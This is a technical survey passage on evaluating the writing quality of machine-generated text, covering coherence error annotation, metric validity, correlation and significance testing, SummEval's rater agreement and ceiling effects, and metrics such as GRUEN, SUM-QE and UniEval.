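A single coherence rating becomes less useful as texts get longer, because a summary of several pages can be mostly clear but confusing in a few places. The alternative is to mark each place where a reader can no longer follow the text and record what went wrong.

In *SNaC* (2022), Goyal, Li and Durrett listed types of coherence errors in machine-written summaries of books and films, such as a sudden change of scene or a character who appears without an introduction. They also collected annotations for about 6,600 sentences in 150 summaries. Developers can use the annotations to see where the errors are and to train a program that finds such errors in new summaries.

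*BooookScore*, by Chang, Lo and colleagues (2024), replaces the human annotators with a language model. The researchers first collected 1,193 human annotations of GPT-4's summaries of 100 recently published books and sorted the errors into eight types. A prompted model then looks for these errors in each sentence of a new summary:

BooookScore = sentences without an error / all sentences

A summary of 100 sentences with errors in 12 of them scores 0.88. The metric needs no reference summary, and a developer can read the flagged sentences to check the result. But the eight types include repetition and unimportant detail, so the score measures more than coherence in the DUC sense. It also weights a slightly abrupt transition the same as a missing event that makes the rest of the plot incomprehensible. Because the metric counts faults sentence by sentence, a summary that is poorly organized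 overall may still score well.

The books were too long for GPT-4 to read at once, so it summarised them in pieces and combined the results. Merging two partial summaries can easily drop a character's introduction. Models that read the whole book at once may therefore make fewer such errors, and the error rates from 2024 are a poor guide to theirs.

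## How metric scores are checked against human judgments

A metric is valid for a dimension such as coherence if its scores reflect how coherent the texts are and not some other property. A high correlation with human ratings is evidence of validity, but not proof. Scores from the released GRUEN program correlated well with the average coherence ratings of different systems, although they don't distinguish a shuffled summary from an intact one.

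Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, list seven kinds of validity from the social sciences. Four of them are especially useful for metrics of writing quality:

- Content validity: the metric covers everything that belongs to the dimension. The repetition rate falls short here as a measure of redundancy because it misses facts restated in new words.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with an accepted measure of the same dimension, usually human ratings.
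- Discriminant validity: the scores don't also follow a different property. The repetition rate tends to rise with the length of a text, even if the text has no needless repetition.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict something observable, such as how much an editor would cut.

According to Chehbouni and colleagues, early papers on LLM judges relied mainly on convergent validity. A judge counted as good if its scores correlated with human ratings. Such a correlation is evidence of a good judge only if the ratings themselves measure the intended quality.

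### From ratings to a correlation

Suppose several systems each write a text for the same inputs, such as news articles. Let xᵢⱼ be the metric's score for the text that system i wrote about input j, and zᵢⱼ the human rating. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give two formulas for N systems and M inputs:

system-level correlation = Corr(x̄ᵢ, z̄ᵢ), over the N systems

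summary-level correlation = (1/M) × Σⱼ Corr(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ), over the N systems for each input j

Here x̄ᵢ and z̄ᵢ are the averages for system i, and Corr can be Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient. The two results can be very different, as an invented example shows. Each cell has the human rating from 1 to 5, followed by the metric's score from 0 to 100:

| System | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 | Average |
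|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 75 | 3 / 75 | 4 / 65 | 4 / 65 | 4.0 / 70 |
| B | 3 / 70 | 4 / 55 | 5 / 60 | 2 / 75 | 3.5 / 65 |
| C | 4 / 60 | 2 / 70 | 3 / 50 | 3 / 60 | 3.0 / 60 |

The averages agree perfectly, so the system-level correlation is 1. But the metric orders only six of the 12 pairs of texts (three per article) the way people do. Kendall's τ is 1/3 for articles 1 and 3 and −1/3 for articles 2 and 4, so the summary-level correlation is 0. The metric scores system B too high on article 4 and too low on article 2, and these errors cancel in the average. A developer who used the metric to find system B's best text would pick the one about article 4, which people rated lowest.

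A system-level correlation is also calculated from few data points, since most collections have ratings for only 10 to 60 systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew systems and articles at random from the data, allowing duplicates, and recalculated the correlation each time. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. For ROUGE-2 and the relevance ratings in SummEval, the interval for Kendall's τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could be ordering anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly.

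Drawing only the articles at random makes the confidence interval too narrow. In a test with another metric on the same data, 95% intervals computed this way contained the correlation for a new set of systems and articles only 70% of the time. Drawing both systems and articles at random raised this to 98%. The choice of systems evidently affects the correlation more than the choice of articles does.

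### Ties

Raters who use a scale from 1 to 5 give many texts the same score, and versions of Kendall's τ differ in how they treat such ties. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, illustrate the problem with six items whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2:

| Metric | Scores | τ_b | τ without tied pairs | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
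| Second | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The first metric gets one of the 15 pairs wrong, because it reverses the last two items. The second gets six wrong, because it finds differences between four items that people rated the same. The usual version, τ_b, hardly distinguishes the two metrics, and a version that ignores ties gives the second a perfect score. The formulas are:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

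τ without tied pairs = (C − D) / (C + D)

pairwise accuracy = (C + T_hm) / all pairs

C is the number of pairs that the metric and the humans order the same way, and D is the number they order differently. T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, T_m is the number tied only in the metric's scores, and T_hm is the number tied in both. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag recommend pairwise accuracy because it gives metrics credit for correctly predicting ties.

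Ties cause another problem when a metric gives every text in a group the same score. Pearson's, Spearman's and most versions of Kendall's coefficient are then undefined, and researchers usually leave the group out of the average. In machine translation data, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag found that they could exploit this by rounding a metric's scores to a few values. Groups of similar translations then had tied scores and were left out, and the remaining, easier groups had a much higher average correlation. Researchers should therefore report how many groups they left out.

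Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem but disadvantages metrics with finely graded scores. In the translation data, a judge based on GPT-4 scored 47 to 70% of the pairs as ties, while a metric that outputs decimals did so for less than 1%. To correct for this, a proposed calibration step introduces ties into a metric's scores before the comparison.

### Testing whether one metric is better than another

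Suppose, using numbers from *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), that two metrics have correlations of 0.72 and 0.70 with the same 500 ratings. The difference could easily be due to chance. Graham and Baldwin (2014) point out in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* that testing separately whether each correlation is above zero doesn't show whether the difference is due to chance. Even if only one of the correlations is significantly above zero, the difference between them may not be significant.

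Williams' test compares the two correlations directly:

t = (r₁₃ − r₂₃) × √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)) / √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ((r₁₃ + r₂₃)²/4)(1 − r₁₂)³)

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃

Here r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the Pearson correlations of the two metrics with the human ratings, r₁₂ is the correlation between the two metrics, and n is the number of data points. A large t means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

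The result depends heavily on r₁₂. If the two metrics correlate at 0.5, t is 0.73, well below the one-sided 5% significance threshold of about 1.65. If they correlate at 0.95, t is 2.04, and the same difference of 0.02 is significant. Metrics that give nearly the same scores also make nearly the same errors, so even a small difference between them is hard to attribute to chance. But with 16 systems as data points instead of 500 texts, t at a correlation of 0.95 falls to 0.33 and the threshold rises to about 1.77.

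When Graham and Baldwin applied the test to metrics from a 2012 translation evaluation, no metric was significantly better than BLEU for every language pair. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that nine metrics were joint winners for Chinese to English in the 2017 edition.

When metrics score summaries, Williams' test may miss real differences between them. Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared ROUGE-1, which counts single words, with a weakened version that scored only a random part of each summary. The test almost never detected that the full version was better. They attribute this mainly to low correlations, about 0.6 over systems and 0.3 over summaries, while correlations in translation are often around 0.9. The test also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for most ratings.

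They recommend a permutation test instead. It puts both metrics' scores on the same scale, swaps the two scores for each summary with a probability of one half, and recalculates the difference between the metrics' correlations with human judgments. If random swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, the real difference is probably not due to chance. This test detected the weakened metric more often than the alternative tests did.

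### SummEval

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, randomly picked 100 articles from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories and obtained summaries of each from 16 systems, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Their table of average ratings has 17 system rows because it includes two versions of one system, which probably explains why Steen and Markert counted 17.

Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

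- Coherence, with a definition taken from the DUC question on structure and coherence.
- Consistency, meaning that the article supports every statement in the summary.
- Fluency, meaning the quality of individual sentences, with a definition based on the DUC question on grammaticality.
- Relevance, meaning that the summary includes only important information. Raters were to take off points for redundancy.

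SummEval has no separate rating for redundancy, focus or referential clarity. Its raters also treated repetition differently from one another. In one summary, an incident "was caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave this summary an average of 1.7 for fluency but 4.3 for relevance, the criterion that mentions redundancy. The crowd workers' averages were between 2.8 and 3.2 on all four criteria.

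Raters saw an article with five summaries at a time, in random order. One of the five was always the reference summary from the news collection, which gave raters a common point of comparison. The references averaged only 3.26 for coherence, while the best system got 4.18. Many were bullet points that the makers of the collection had joined into a paragraph.

The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, had at least 10,000 approved tasks, and earned about 12 dollars an hour. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarisation and the third had written a senior thesis on it.

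### How far the raters agreed

Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The crowd workers had an α of 0.49 and the experts only 0.41. In a second round, the experts could see each other's scores and rechecked ratings that differed by more than two points, and their α rose to 0.71. Some of the increase may come from experts moving towards their colleagues' scores. The α of 0.41 is therefore the better estimate of how closely experts agree when they work independently, although the 0.71 is often treated as a reason to trust the data.

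The correlation between the experts' average ratings and the crowd's was close to 0. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, broke the agreement down by criterion. The first column of figures below compares each expert with the median of the other two and averages the results. The second compares the crowd's median with the experts' median:

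| Criterion | Expert with other experts (α) | Crowd with experts (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Krippendorff's α compares the scores themselves as well as their order, so it falls when one group is stricter than the other. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts gave mostly 5s for consistency and fluency. The negative values therefore don't mean that the crowd preferred the worse summaries.

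The crowd workers also barely distinguished the criteria. Their median ratings for any two criteria agreed with an α between 0.36 and 0.57. They may have formed an overall impression of each summary and used it for all four ratings. A metric that correlates with such ratings could be measuring general quality, or an irrelevant property such as length, so the expert ratings are safer for testing a metric of one dimension.

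### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when most texts get the top rating, which leaves few differences for a metric to predict. In SummEval, the experts' median fluency rating was 5, the top rating, for 86% of the summaries. Haldar and colleagues point out that a judge who always answered 5 would agree with the experts 86% of the time. Such a judge couldn't rank any summary above another.

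This judge's measured performance depends on the statistic. Its correlation with the experts is undefined because its scores never vary. Krippendorff's α would be 0 or slightly lower. Pairwise accuracy would be at least 74%, because both summaries have a median of 5 in about 74% of all pairs (0.86²). A paper that reports agreement or pairwise accuracy on fluency should also report the score a constant answer would get.

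The ceiling also affects system averages. Fifteen of the 17 system rows in the SummEval table average between 4.42 and 4.94 for fluency, and the other two average 3.65 and 3.97. A metric could get a high Pearson correlation just by giving very low scores to those two, even if it ordered the other 15 at random. Kendall's τ is less sensitive to such outliers. In an example from Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, adding one extreme data point raised Pearson's r to 0.99 but Kendall's τ only to 0.82. Coherence is a better test because its system averages are more spread out, from 2.28 to 4.18.

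Dialogue data have a milder form of the problem. In Zhu and Bhat's data, 64% of the naturalness ratings are good and 7% are bad, so two responses picked at random include one good and one bad only about 9% of the time. Most other pairs differ little or not at all, so a metric's correlation depends largely on distinctions that raters may not make reliably. This may be one reason for a finding by Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *Data-driven Natural Language Generation*. They tested 21 metrics on three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and found that the metrics didn't correlate well enough with human preferences to be useful.

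Even when experts mark individual errors, many translations can still tie for the top score. Professional translators marked the errors in the English-to-German data that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag used, but 53% of the pairs of translations were tied. In 40% of all pairs, neither translation had any errors.

Researchers can also deliberately choose a mix of good and bad texts. For another set of ratings of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, researchers used automatic scores to choose the mix. Deutsch, Dror and Roth found higher correlations and narrower confidence intervals on those ratings than on SummEval, but warn that such a mix is easier to score and less like what systems produce. A metric that does well on it may still fail to distinguish two good summaries.

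### Ratings for other kinds of text

There are fewer ratings of writing quality outside news summaries, and most cover only one or two dimensions. For stories, the HANNA collection has ratings for coherence but not for grammar or repetition. For dialogue, researchers often use ratings of how natural Topical-Chat replies sound and whether they fit the conversation. For grammaticality and fluency, Ito and colleagues list a collection of sentences from systems that correct grammatical errors. For coherence, they list the Grammarly Corpus of Discourse Coherence, in which people labelled English texts as low, medium or high, and similar collections in Danish and Chinese.

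Human judgments of writing quality are especially scarce for long texts. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) uses ratings of summaries from 12 systems, covering 18 scientific papers and 18 government reports. The raters judged only factual consistency and relevance, so these data can't show whether a metric measures writing quality. The few judgments that do cover it include the error annotations from SNaC and BooookScore and the expert scores that Fan and colleagues collected.

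The newest of these ratings are for systems from 2025, so none covers the strongest models of late 2026. SummEval is still in use, although its systems date from 2017 to 2019. *Beyond Consensus* (August 2026) tested LLM judges on 700 SummEval summaries. Haldar and colleagues caution that the summaries contain more surface errors than current models would produce. A metric could do well on SummEval by detecting repeated words and broken sentences, but have little to detect in newer text. If 86% of these older summaries already have top marks for fluency, newer summaries rated on the same scale would probably show an even stronger ceiling effect.

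### How often researchers check their judges

Developers who use an LLM judge on a new kind of text can collect a small set of human ratings to check it, but few papers do. Yang and colleagues used three language models to extract information from 14,171 papers from four conferences, 3,334 of which were about the main text generation tasks. Of these 3,334 papers, 679 used an LLM judge and 254 compared the judge with human ratings, which is 37% of the papers with a judge and under 8% of the 3,334. In 2025, when more papers used LLM judges than human evaluation, 16% of all papers made this comparison, or roughly a third of those with a judge.

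Another 179 papers used both humans and an LLM judge but didn't compare them. In 76% of these papers, the humans and the judge rated at least one of the same criteria, so comparing them would have taken almost no extra work.

After accounting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. The earlier figures therefore don't show that LLM judges are simply replacing people. Yang and colleagues extracted the data automatically, but on 110 papers their results matched human annotators 95% of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge and 90% of the time on whether it used human evaluation.

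### Inconsistent names and definitions

Even a careful comparison means little if the judge and the human raters defined a criterion differently. In 2020, Howcroft and colleagues reviewed twenty years of human evaluation in text generation. According to Chehbouni and colleagues' summary of the review, papers defined the same criteria differently or not at all, and often gave raters vague instructions.

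Chehbouni and colleagues found the same problem in how papers on LLM judges used the fluency ratings in SummEval. The human raters had scored from 1 to 5 whether individual sentences were well written and grammatically correct. One paper also asked its judge about spelling, punctuation and word choice, and used scores from 1 to 3. Another described the lowest score as "disfluency", a word that usually refers to a problem with speech. A third gave no definition and asked which of two summaries was more fluent "relative to the passage", which could lead a judge to consider the content too. All three papers compared their results with the same human ratings.

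Small differences in how a definition is worded can matter a great deal. The SummEval paper's definition of fluency rules out capitalisation errors, but the summaries are entirely in lower case. A judge that followed the definition strictly would mark down nearly all of them, while the experts evidently ignored the missing capitals. Haldar and colleagues suspect that their rubric, which included this definition, contributed to the negative agreement between their judges and the experts on fluency.

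QCET, a 2024 taxonomy of 111 quality criteria, is one attempt to standardise the terms. It separates, for example, qualities of the output itself from qualities that depend on the input, a target text or an outside standard. The DUC dimensions belong mostly to the first group. Yang and colleagues used a program to sort the criteria from their papers into this taxonomy, and added six categories for criteria that didn't fit. Two people who checked a sample rated the sorting 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. But the program was given only the name of each criterion, so two papers that meant different things by "coherence" would still have ended up in the same category.

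## Metrics that combine the dimensions

A developer can't judge whether a text is well written overall from a score for one dimension, so researchers have built metrics that each cover most of the DUC dimensions. Some give a separate score for each dimension, while others add the scores up into a single number.

### Ranking summaries with nine groups of features

In 2010, Pitler and colleagues used nine groups of features to predict the ratings for each of the five DUC questions. The table shows how often each group picked the better of two summaries of the same articles, in per cent:

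| Feature group | What it records | Grammaticality | Non-redundancy | Referential clarity | Focus | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Probability of words and short word sequences | 66.3 | 57.6 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| Named entities | How the summary introduces people and other names | 52.9 | 54.4 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| Noun phrase syntax | Kinds of words inside noun phrases | 59.0 | 50.8 | 59.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
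| Cohesive devices | Number of pronouns, connectives and similar links | 56.8 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Continuity | Similarity of neighbouring sentences, antecedents, comparison with the source | 61.7 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 65.4 | 70.4 |
| Sentence fluency | 38 features such as sentence length and number of fragments | 69.4 | 52.5 | 64.4 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Coh-Metrix | 54 readability and cohesion measures from an existing tool | 65.5 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 63.0 | 62.4 |
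| Word coherence | Words that often occur in neighbouring sentences | 54.7 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Entity grid | Transitions between the roles of entities | 61.3 | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| All nine combined | | 71.0 | 68.6 | 73.1 | 67.4 | 70.7 |

The researchers trained on the DUC 2006 summaries and tested on those from 2007. For each group and each question, a program learned feature weights from pairs of summaries, as in Barzilay and Lapata's work on the entity grid. A second program then learned to combine the nine scores. To get scores for summaries that the first program hadn't been trained on, the researchers left out one topic at a time, trained on the other 49 and scored the omitted topic's summaries.

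Continuity was the best single group for referential clarity, focus and structure. For structure, the other eight groups added almost nothing to it.

Comparing whole systems was much easier. With each system's scores averaged over the 45 topics of 2007, the best group for each question correctly ordered 88% to 93% of the roughly 500 pairs of systems. Some of the system-level results are suspiciously good. The entity grid, which doesn't check whether sentences are well formed, ordered the systems by grammaticality with 90.2% accuracy. Pitler and colleagues think this is because the systems with better structure also tended to write more grammatical sentences. Word coherence was 76% to 88% accurate for systems but hardly better than guessing for single summaries.

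To estimate how the features would work on newly written text instead of copied sentences, the researchers also tested them on the NIST assessors' own summaries. Continuity was no longer the best group of features. For focus, it reached 61.4%, while language models and sentence fluency each reached 71.9%. However, the published percentages imply that only about 50 to 90 pairs per question remained after ties were removed, so a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

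### SUM-QE: learning the five ratings with BERT

In 2019, Xenouleas and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features with BERT. In their metric, SUM-QE, BERT turns a summary into a vector h, and a linear formula turns h into a predicted rating for DUC question i:

Sᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the constant bᵢ and BERT itself until the predictions are close to the human ratings. One version has a separate copy of BERT for each of the five questions, and two other versions use one BERT for all five.

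The researchers trained on two of the DUC years from 2005 to 2007 and tested on the third. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the average predicted and average human ratings of the 32 to 35 systems. The first number in each cell is for separate copies of BERT, and the second is for a shared BERT with five linear formulas:

| Quality | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
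| Non-redundancy | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| Referential clarity | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
| Focus | 0.65 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.82 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.54 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.92 |

Sharing helped with structure in all three years and with focus in two. The researchers connect this with the high correlation between the human ratings for these two qualities. But the evidence is weak, because the two shared versions are mathematically equivalent and still gave quite different results. For non-redundancy in 2006, one had a correlation of 0.63 and the other 0.79. The versions differed only in how the program combined the five prediction errors during training.

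An older type of neural network, trained on the same ratings, correlated at only 0.12 with grammaticality on the 2007 data, so much of SUM-QE's accuracy probably comes from what BERT had already learned from ordinary text.

SUM-QE's weakest result is for non-redundancy in 2005. The systems' average human ratings for this quality were all between 4 and 5, with less spread than for any other quality or year. SUM-QE's predictions were in the right range, and closer to the human ratings than its predictions for referential clarity, which had a far higher correlation. But the systems differed so little in redundancy that small errors were enough to put them in the wrong order.

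ROUGE did even worse, with even its best version correlating negatively with non-redundancy in all three years (−0.12, −0.40 and −0.30). Xenouleas and colleagues attribute this to ROUGE not taking repetition into account. The 2006 correlation may also be negative because ROUGE mostly measures content, and systems with better content tended to get lower non-redundancy ratings that year.

### GRUEN: adding four scores

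GRUEN, from 2020, is the sum of its scores for grammaticality, redundancy, focus and coherence:

Y = y_g + y_r + y_f + y_c

The last three scores are at most 0, so they work as deductions from the grammaticality score. Very different texts can therefore get the same total, as these invented scores show:

| Text | Grammaticality | Redundancy | Focus | Coherence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clumsy sentences | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
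| B: one sentence almost copied from another | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C: a stray sentence in the middle | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

A developer who sees only the total can't tell whether to work on the grammar, the repetition or the choice of sentences. The total may also stay the same when a new version of a system repeats itself less but writes worse sentences. Publishing the four scores next to the total would solve both problems without extra work.

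Adding the scores also weights each fault relative to the others. An exact copy of a sentence lowers the total by 0.4, while the summary about the boy in the drain, which Zhu and Bhat chose as an example of incomprehensible order, gets a coherence score of −0.1. In DUC 2006, by contrast, structure influenced the assessors' overall scores more than non-redundancy did. The released program leaves out coherence, so it would give text C a total of 0.6.

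### How well GRUEN's total agrees with people

Zhu and Bhat tested GRUEN on seven datasets from four tasks. TAC-2011 comes from the Text Analysis Conference, another NIST series. The dialogue data consist of replies about restaurants and hotels. The table shows Spearman correlations over single texts, and its last column has the best result among the metrics that use references:

| Data | Texts | Human rating | GRUEN | SUM-QE | Best with references |
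|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | 2,086 | Overall linguistic quality | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Summaries, TAC-2011 | 4,488 | Readability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Dialogue, BAGEL | 404 | Fluency and grammar | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dialogue, SFREST | 1,181 | Fluency and grammar | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Dialogue, SFHOTEL | 875 | Fluency and grammar | 0.44 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Simplification | 350 | Grammar | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
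| Compression | 2,955 | Grammar | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

GRUEN has the highest correlation in every row except TAC-2011, where its correlation and SUM-QE's both round to 0.40. Williams' test still found a significant difference between the two, but with 4,488 texts it can detect differences too small to matter to a developer. The gap was larger at the system level, where GRUEN's correlation over the 51 summarisers was 0.87 and SUM-QE's was 0.76. GRUEN's small lead in simplification could be due to chance.

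Only the two summary datasets really test the combination of modules. A text with one sentence has no pairs of sentences, so its redundancy and focus scores are always 0. The simplification outputs are single sentences, the compression outputs have one or two, and most of the dialogue replies are probably just as short. On these five datasets, GRUEN is therefore little more than its grammaticality module. That module seems to work well. On what appear to be the same compressed texts, GRUEN had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, compared with the 0.454 that Kann and colleagues reported for SLOR.

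The CNN/Daily Mail data also include the number of edits people made to improve each summary. GRUEN's correlation with this number was −0.60, compared with −0.51 for SUM-QE and −0.24 for the best version of ROUGE. The number of edits is useful evidence because it reflects the work needed to fix bad writing more directly than a rating from 1 to 3 does.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the human raters. On the 1,323 summaries whose raters all gave the same overall score, GRUEN's correlation with overall quality rose from 0.52 to 0.58, though these summaries may also be easier to judge.

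### What each module adds

To see what each module contributes, Zhu and Bhat started with grammaticality alone, then added focus, redundancy and coherence in that order. Grammaticality accounted for most of the agreement with grammar ratings, while focus and redundancy mainly improved agreement with non-redundancy ratings and with the number of edits. Zhu and Bhat suggest that coherence added little because it may be too high-level for models or human raters to capture easily.

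A simpler explanation is the choice of data. The experiment used the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, which are rated for grammar, non-redundancy and overall quality but not for coherence. They average fewer than four sentences, which leaves little room for errors in sentence order. Even a perfect coherence module might have added little. The experiment therefore can't show whether GRUEN's module measures coherence badly or whether the ratings didn't depend on coherence.

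### Whether GRUEN is unsupervised

Zhu and Bhat call GRUEN unsupervised and say it needs no human judgments for a new task. They also report choosing all its hyperparameters (settings not learned in training) to maximise the Spearman correlation with human judgments on a separate validation set. These include the four redundancy thresholds, the focus threshold and the penalty sizes. The grammaticality module was also trained on CoLA, whose labels are linguists' judgments.

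GRUEN is therefore unsupervised only in a loose sense. Still, fitting a handful of settings to ratings carries much less risk of overfitting than fitting all of BERT's roughly 110 million parameters, as SUM-QE does. Users also don't need new ratings to run GRUEN. But its settings suit the kind of text in the validation set, and an 80% overlap threshold may not be right for a legal contract or a recipe, so it is worth checking a few of GRUEN's penalties by hand when using it on new material.

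### Training on damaged texts

A developer without human ratings can create bad examples by damaging good ones. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Reference-Free Summary Quality Evaluation via Contrastive Learning*, took human-written summaries and made three damaged versions of each. In one they deleted 20% of the words, in another they shuffled words or sentences, and in the third they added unnecessary sentences from the article. They then trained BERT to give the original a higher score than each damaged version:

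loss = max(0, 1 − (score of original − score of damaged version))

The loss is 0 once the original is at least one point ahead. The score itself combines writing and content:

score = 0.01 × L + S

L is an average log-probability of the summary's words, and S is the cosine similarity between the summary and the article. With these weights, a fall in L from −2 to −7 lowers the score by only 0.05, the same as a fall in S from 0.80 to 0.75. As with GRUEN's total, a low score doesn't show which part caused it.

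### UniEval: one question for each dimension

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, also trained on damaged texts but kept the dimensions apart. Their metric, UniEval, is a version of T5, a Google language model that takes text as input and writes text as output. It receives the generated text, usually with its source, and a question such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

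score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Some of UniEval's scores, such as relevance, can involve a reference text.

One of the paper's examples shows why separate scores are useful. A summary about the footballer Harry Kane has three grammatical sentences that don't fit together. On a scale from 0 to 1, experts gave it 0 for coherence and 1 for fluency, and UniEval gave it 0.04 and 0.92. An average of the two scores would have hidden the fact that the summary was fluent but incoherent.

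The training has two stages. In the first, the model practises answering yes-or-no questions on about 185,000 examples from related tasks. It decides, for instance, whether one sentence entails another, whether a sentence is the opening of a given news article, and whether a sentence from CoLA is acceptable. The second stage uses 30,000 summaries for each dimension, half of them human-written and half damaged:

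| Dimension | Damage |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Replace one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary |
| Consistency | Change names, numbers or other words so that the facts are wrong |
| Fluency | Repeat, delete or shuffle a short run of words |
| Relevance | Replace several sentences |

These rules define the dimensions differently from DUC. Under DUC's definitions, a sentence from another summary is mainly a fault of focus. Repeated words are a fault of fluency here, but DUC counts them as redundancy. None of the rules changes the order of whole sentences. The rules damage summaries in almost the same way for relevance as for coherence, which probably explains why a version trained only for relevance predicted coherence ratings almost as well as one trained only for coherence (Spearman correlations of 0.54 and 0.55).

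Zhong and colleagues point out that a sentence damaged by removing a few unimportant words may still be fluent, but it is labeled as bad in the training data.

Training on all four dimensions at once made the model worse at scoring coherence. The researchers therefore added the dimensions one at a time, mixing in some examples from the earlier ones so that the model wouldn't get worse at those. This raised the correlation with coherence ratings on SummEval from 0.50 to 0.58. Leaving out the first training stage lowered it to 0.48.

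On SummEval, UniEval had correlations of 0.58 for coherence and 0.45 for fluency, compared with 0.45 and 0.36 for BARTScore. For dialogue, a version trained on damaged replies had correlations of 0.51 for naturalness and 0.61 for coherence, compared with 0.33 and 0.38 for USR, an earlier dialogue metric.

### Transfer to new questions and tasks

In principle, a user can measure a new quality with UniEval just by changing the question. Zhong and colleagues asked the dialogue version whether replies were understandable, a quality it had not been trained to score. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for the best variant of USR.

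The summary version of UniEval was also tested on a different task, turning data about restaurants and hotels into sentences. The question for naturalness was whether the text was "a fluent utterance". UniEval's correlations were 0.33 for restaurants and 0.32 for hotels, slightly better than BARTScore's 0.29 for both. But a model given only the first stage of training did just as well, at 0.35 and 0.31. Training on damaged summaries therefore did not improve how well the model judged naturalness on the new task, although it did help the model judge how informative the sentences were.

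GRUEN's correlations with naturalness were 0.24 on its own restaurant data and 0.44 on its own hotel data, so neither metric is clearly better for this kind of text. The two papers may not have used the same human ratings.

### Use in recent work

Researchers who use GRUEN don't always report its module scores. *GPT-Powered Elicitation Interview Script Generator for Requirements Engineering Training* (Görer and Aydemir, 2024) reports only the total for four generated practice interviews, in which an analyst asks a client what a new program should do. The total averaged between 0.77 and 0.82 for each speaker in each script. Görer and Aydemir scored every turn separately, so repetition across turns or a confusing order of questions couldn't affect the total.

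An expert gave all four scripts 4 out of 5 for both naturalness and coherence, but noticed phrases that belong in writing rather than speech, such as an interviewer announcing "the next section". GRUEN has no module that detects this fault. The expert's scores and GRUEN's both vary too little to show whether the two agree.

There is little evidence that developers still use SUM-QE or the full GRUEN metric in 2025 and 2026, but parts of them remain in use. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) suggests using a CoLA classifier, much like GRUEN's, to check whether sentences are well formed. *Insertion Language Models* (2025) uses an LLM judge to rate grammaticality, non-redundancy and coherence separately. The coherence prompt in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) quotes the DUC question. A 2025 survey by Ito and colleagues still discusses GRUEN's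 methods.

Reference-based metrics are still common. *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes a collection of 48 widely used metrics, of which 29 need a reference and 19 don't.

SummEval allows a rough comparison between UniEval and newer methods. *SLMJury* (2026) tested fairly small language models as judges. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Metric or judge | Coherence | Fluency |
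|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 as judge | 0.62 | 0.42 |
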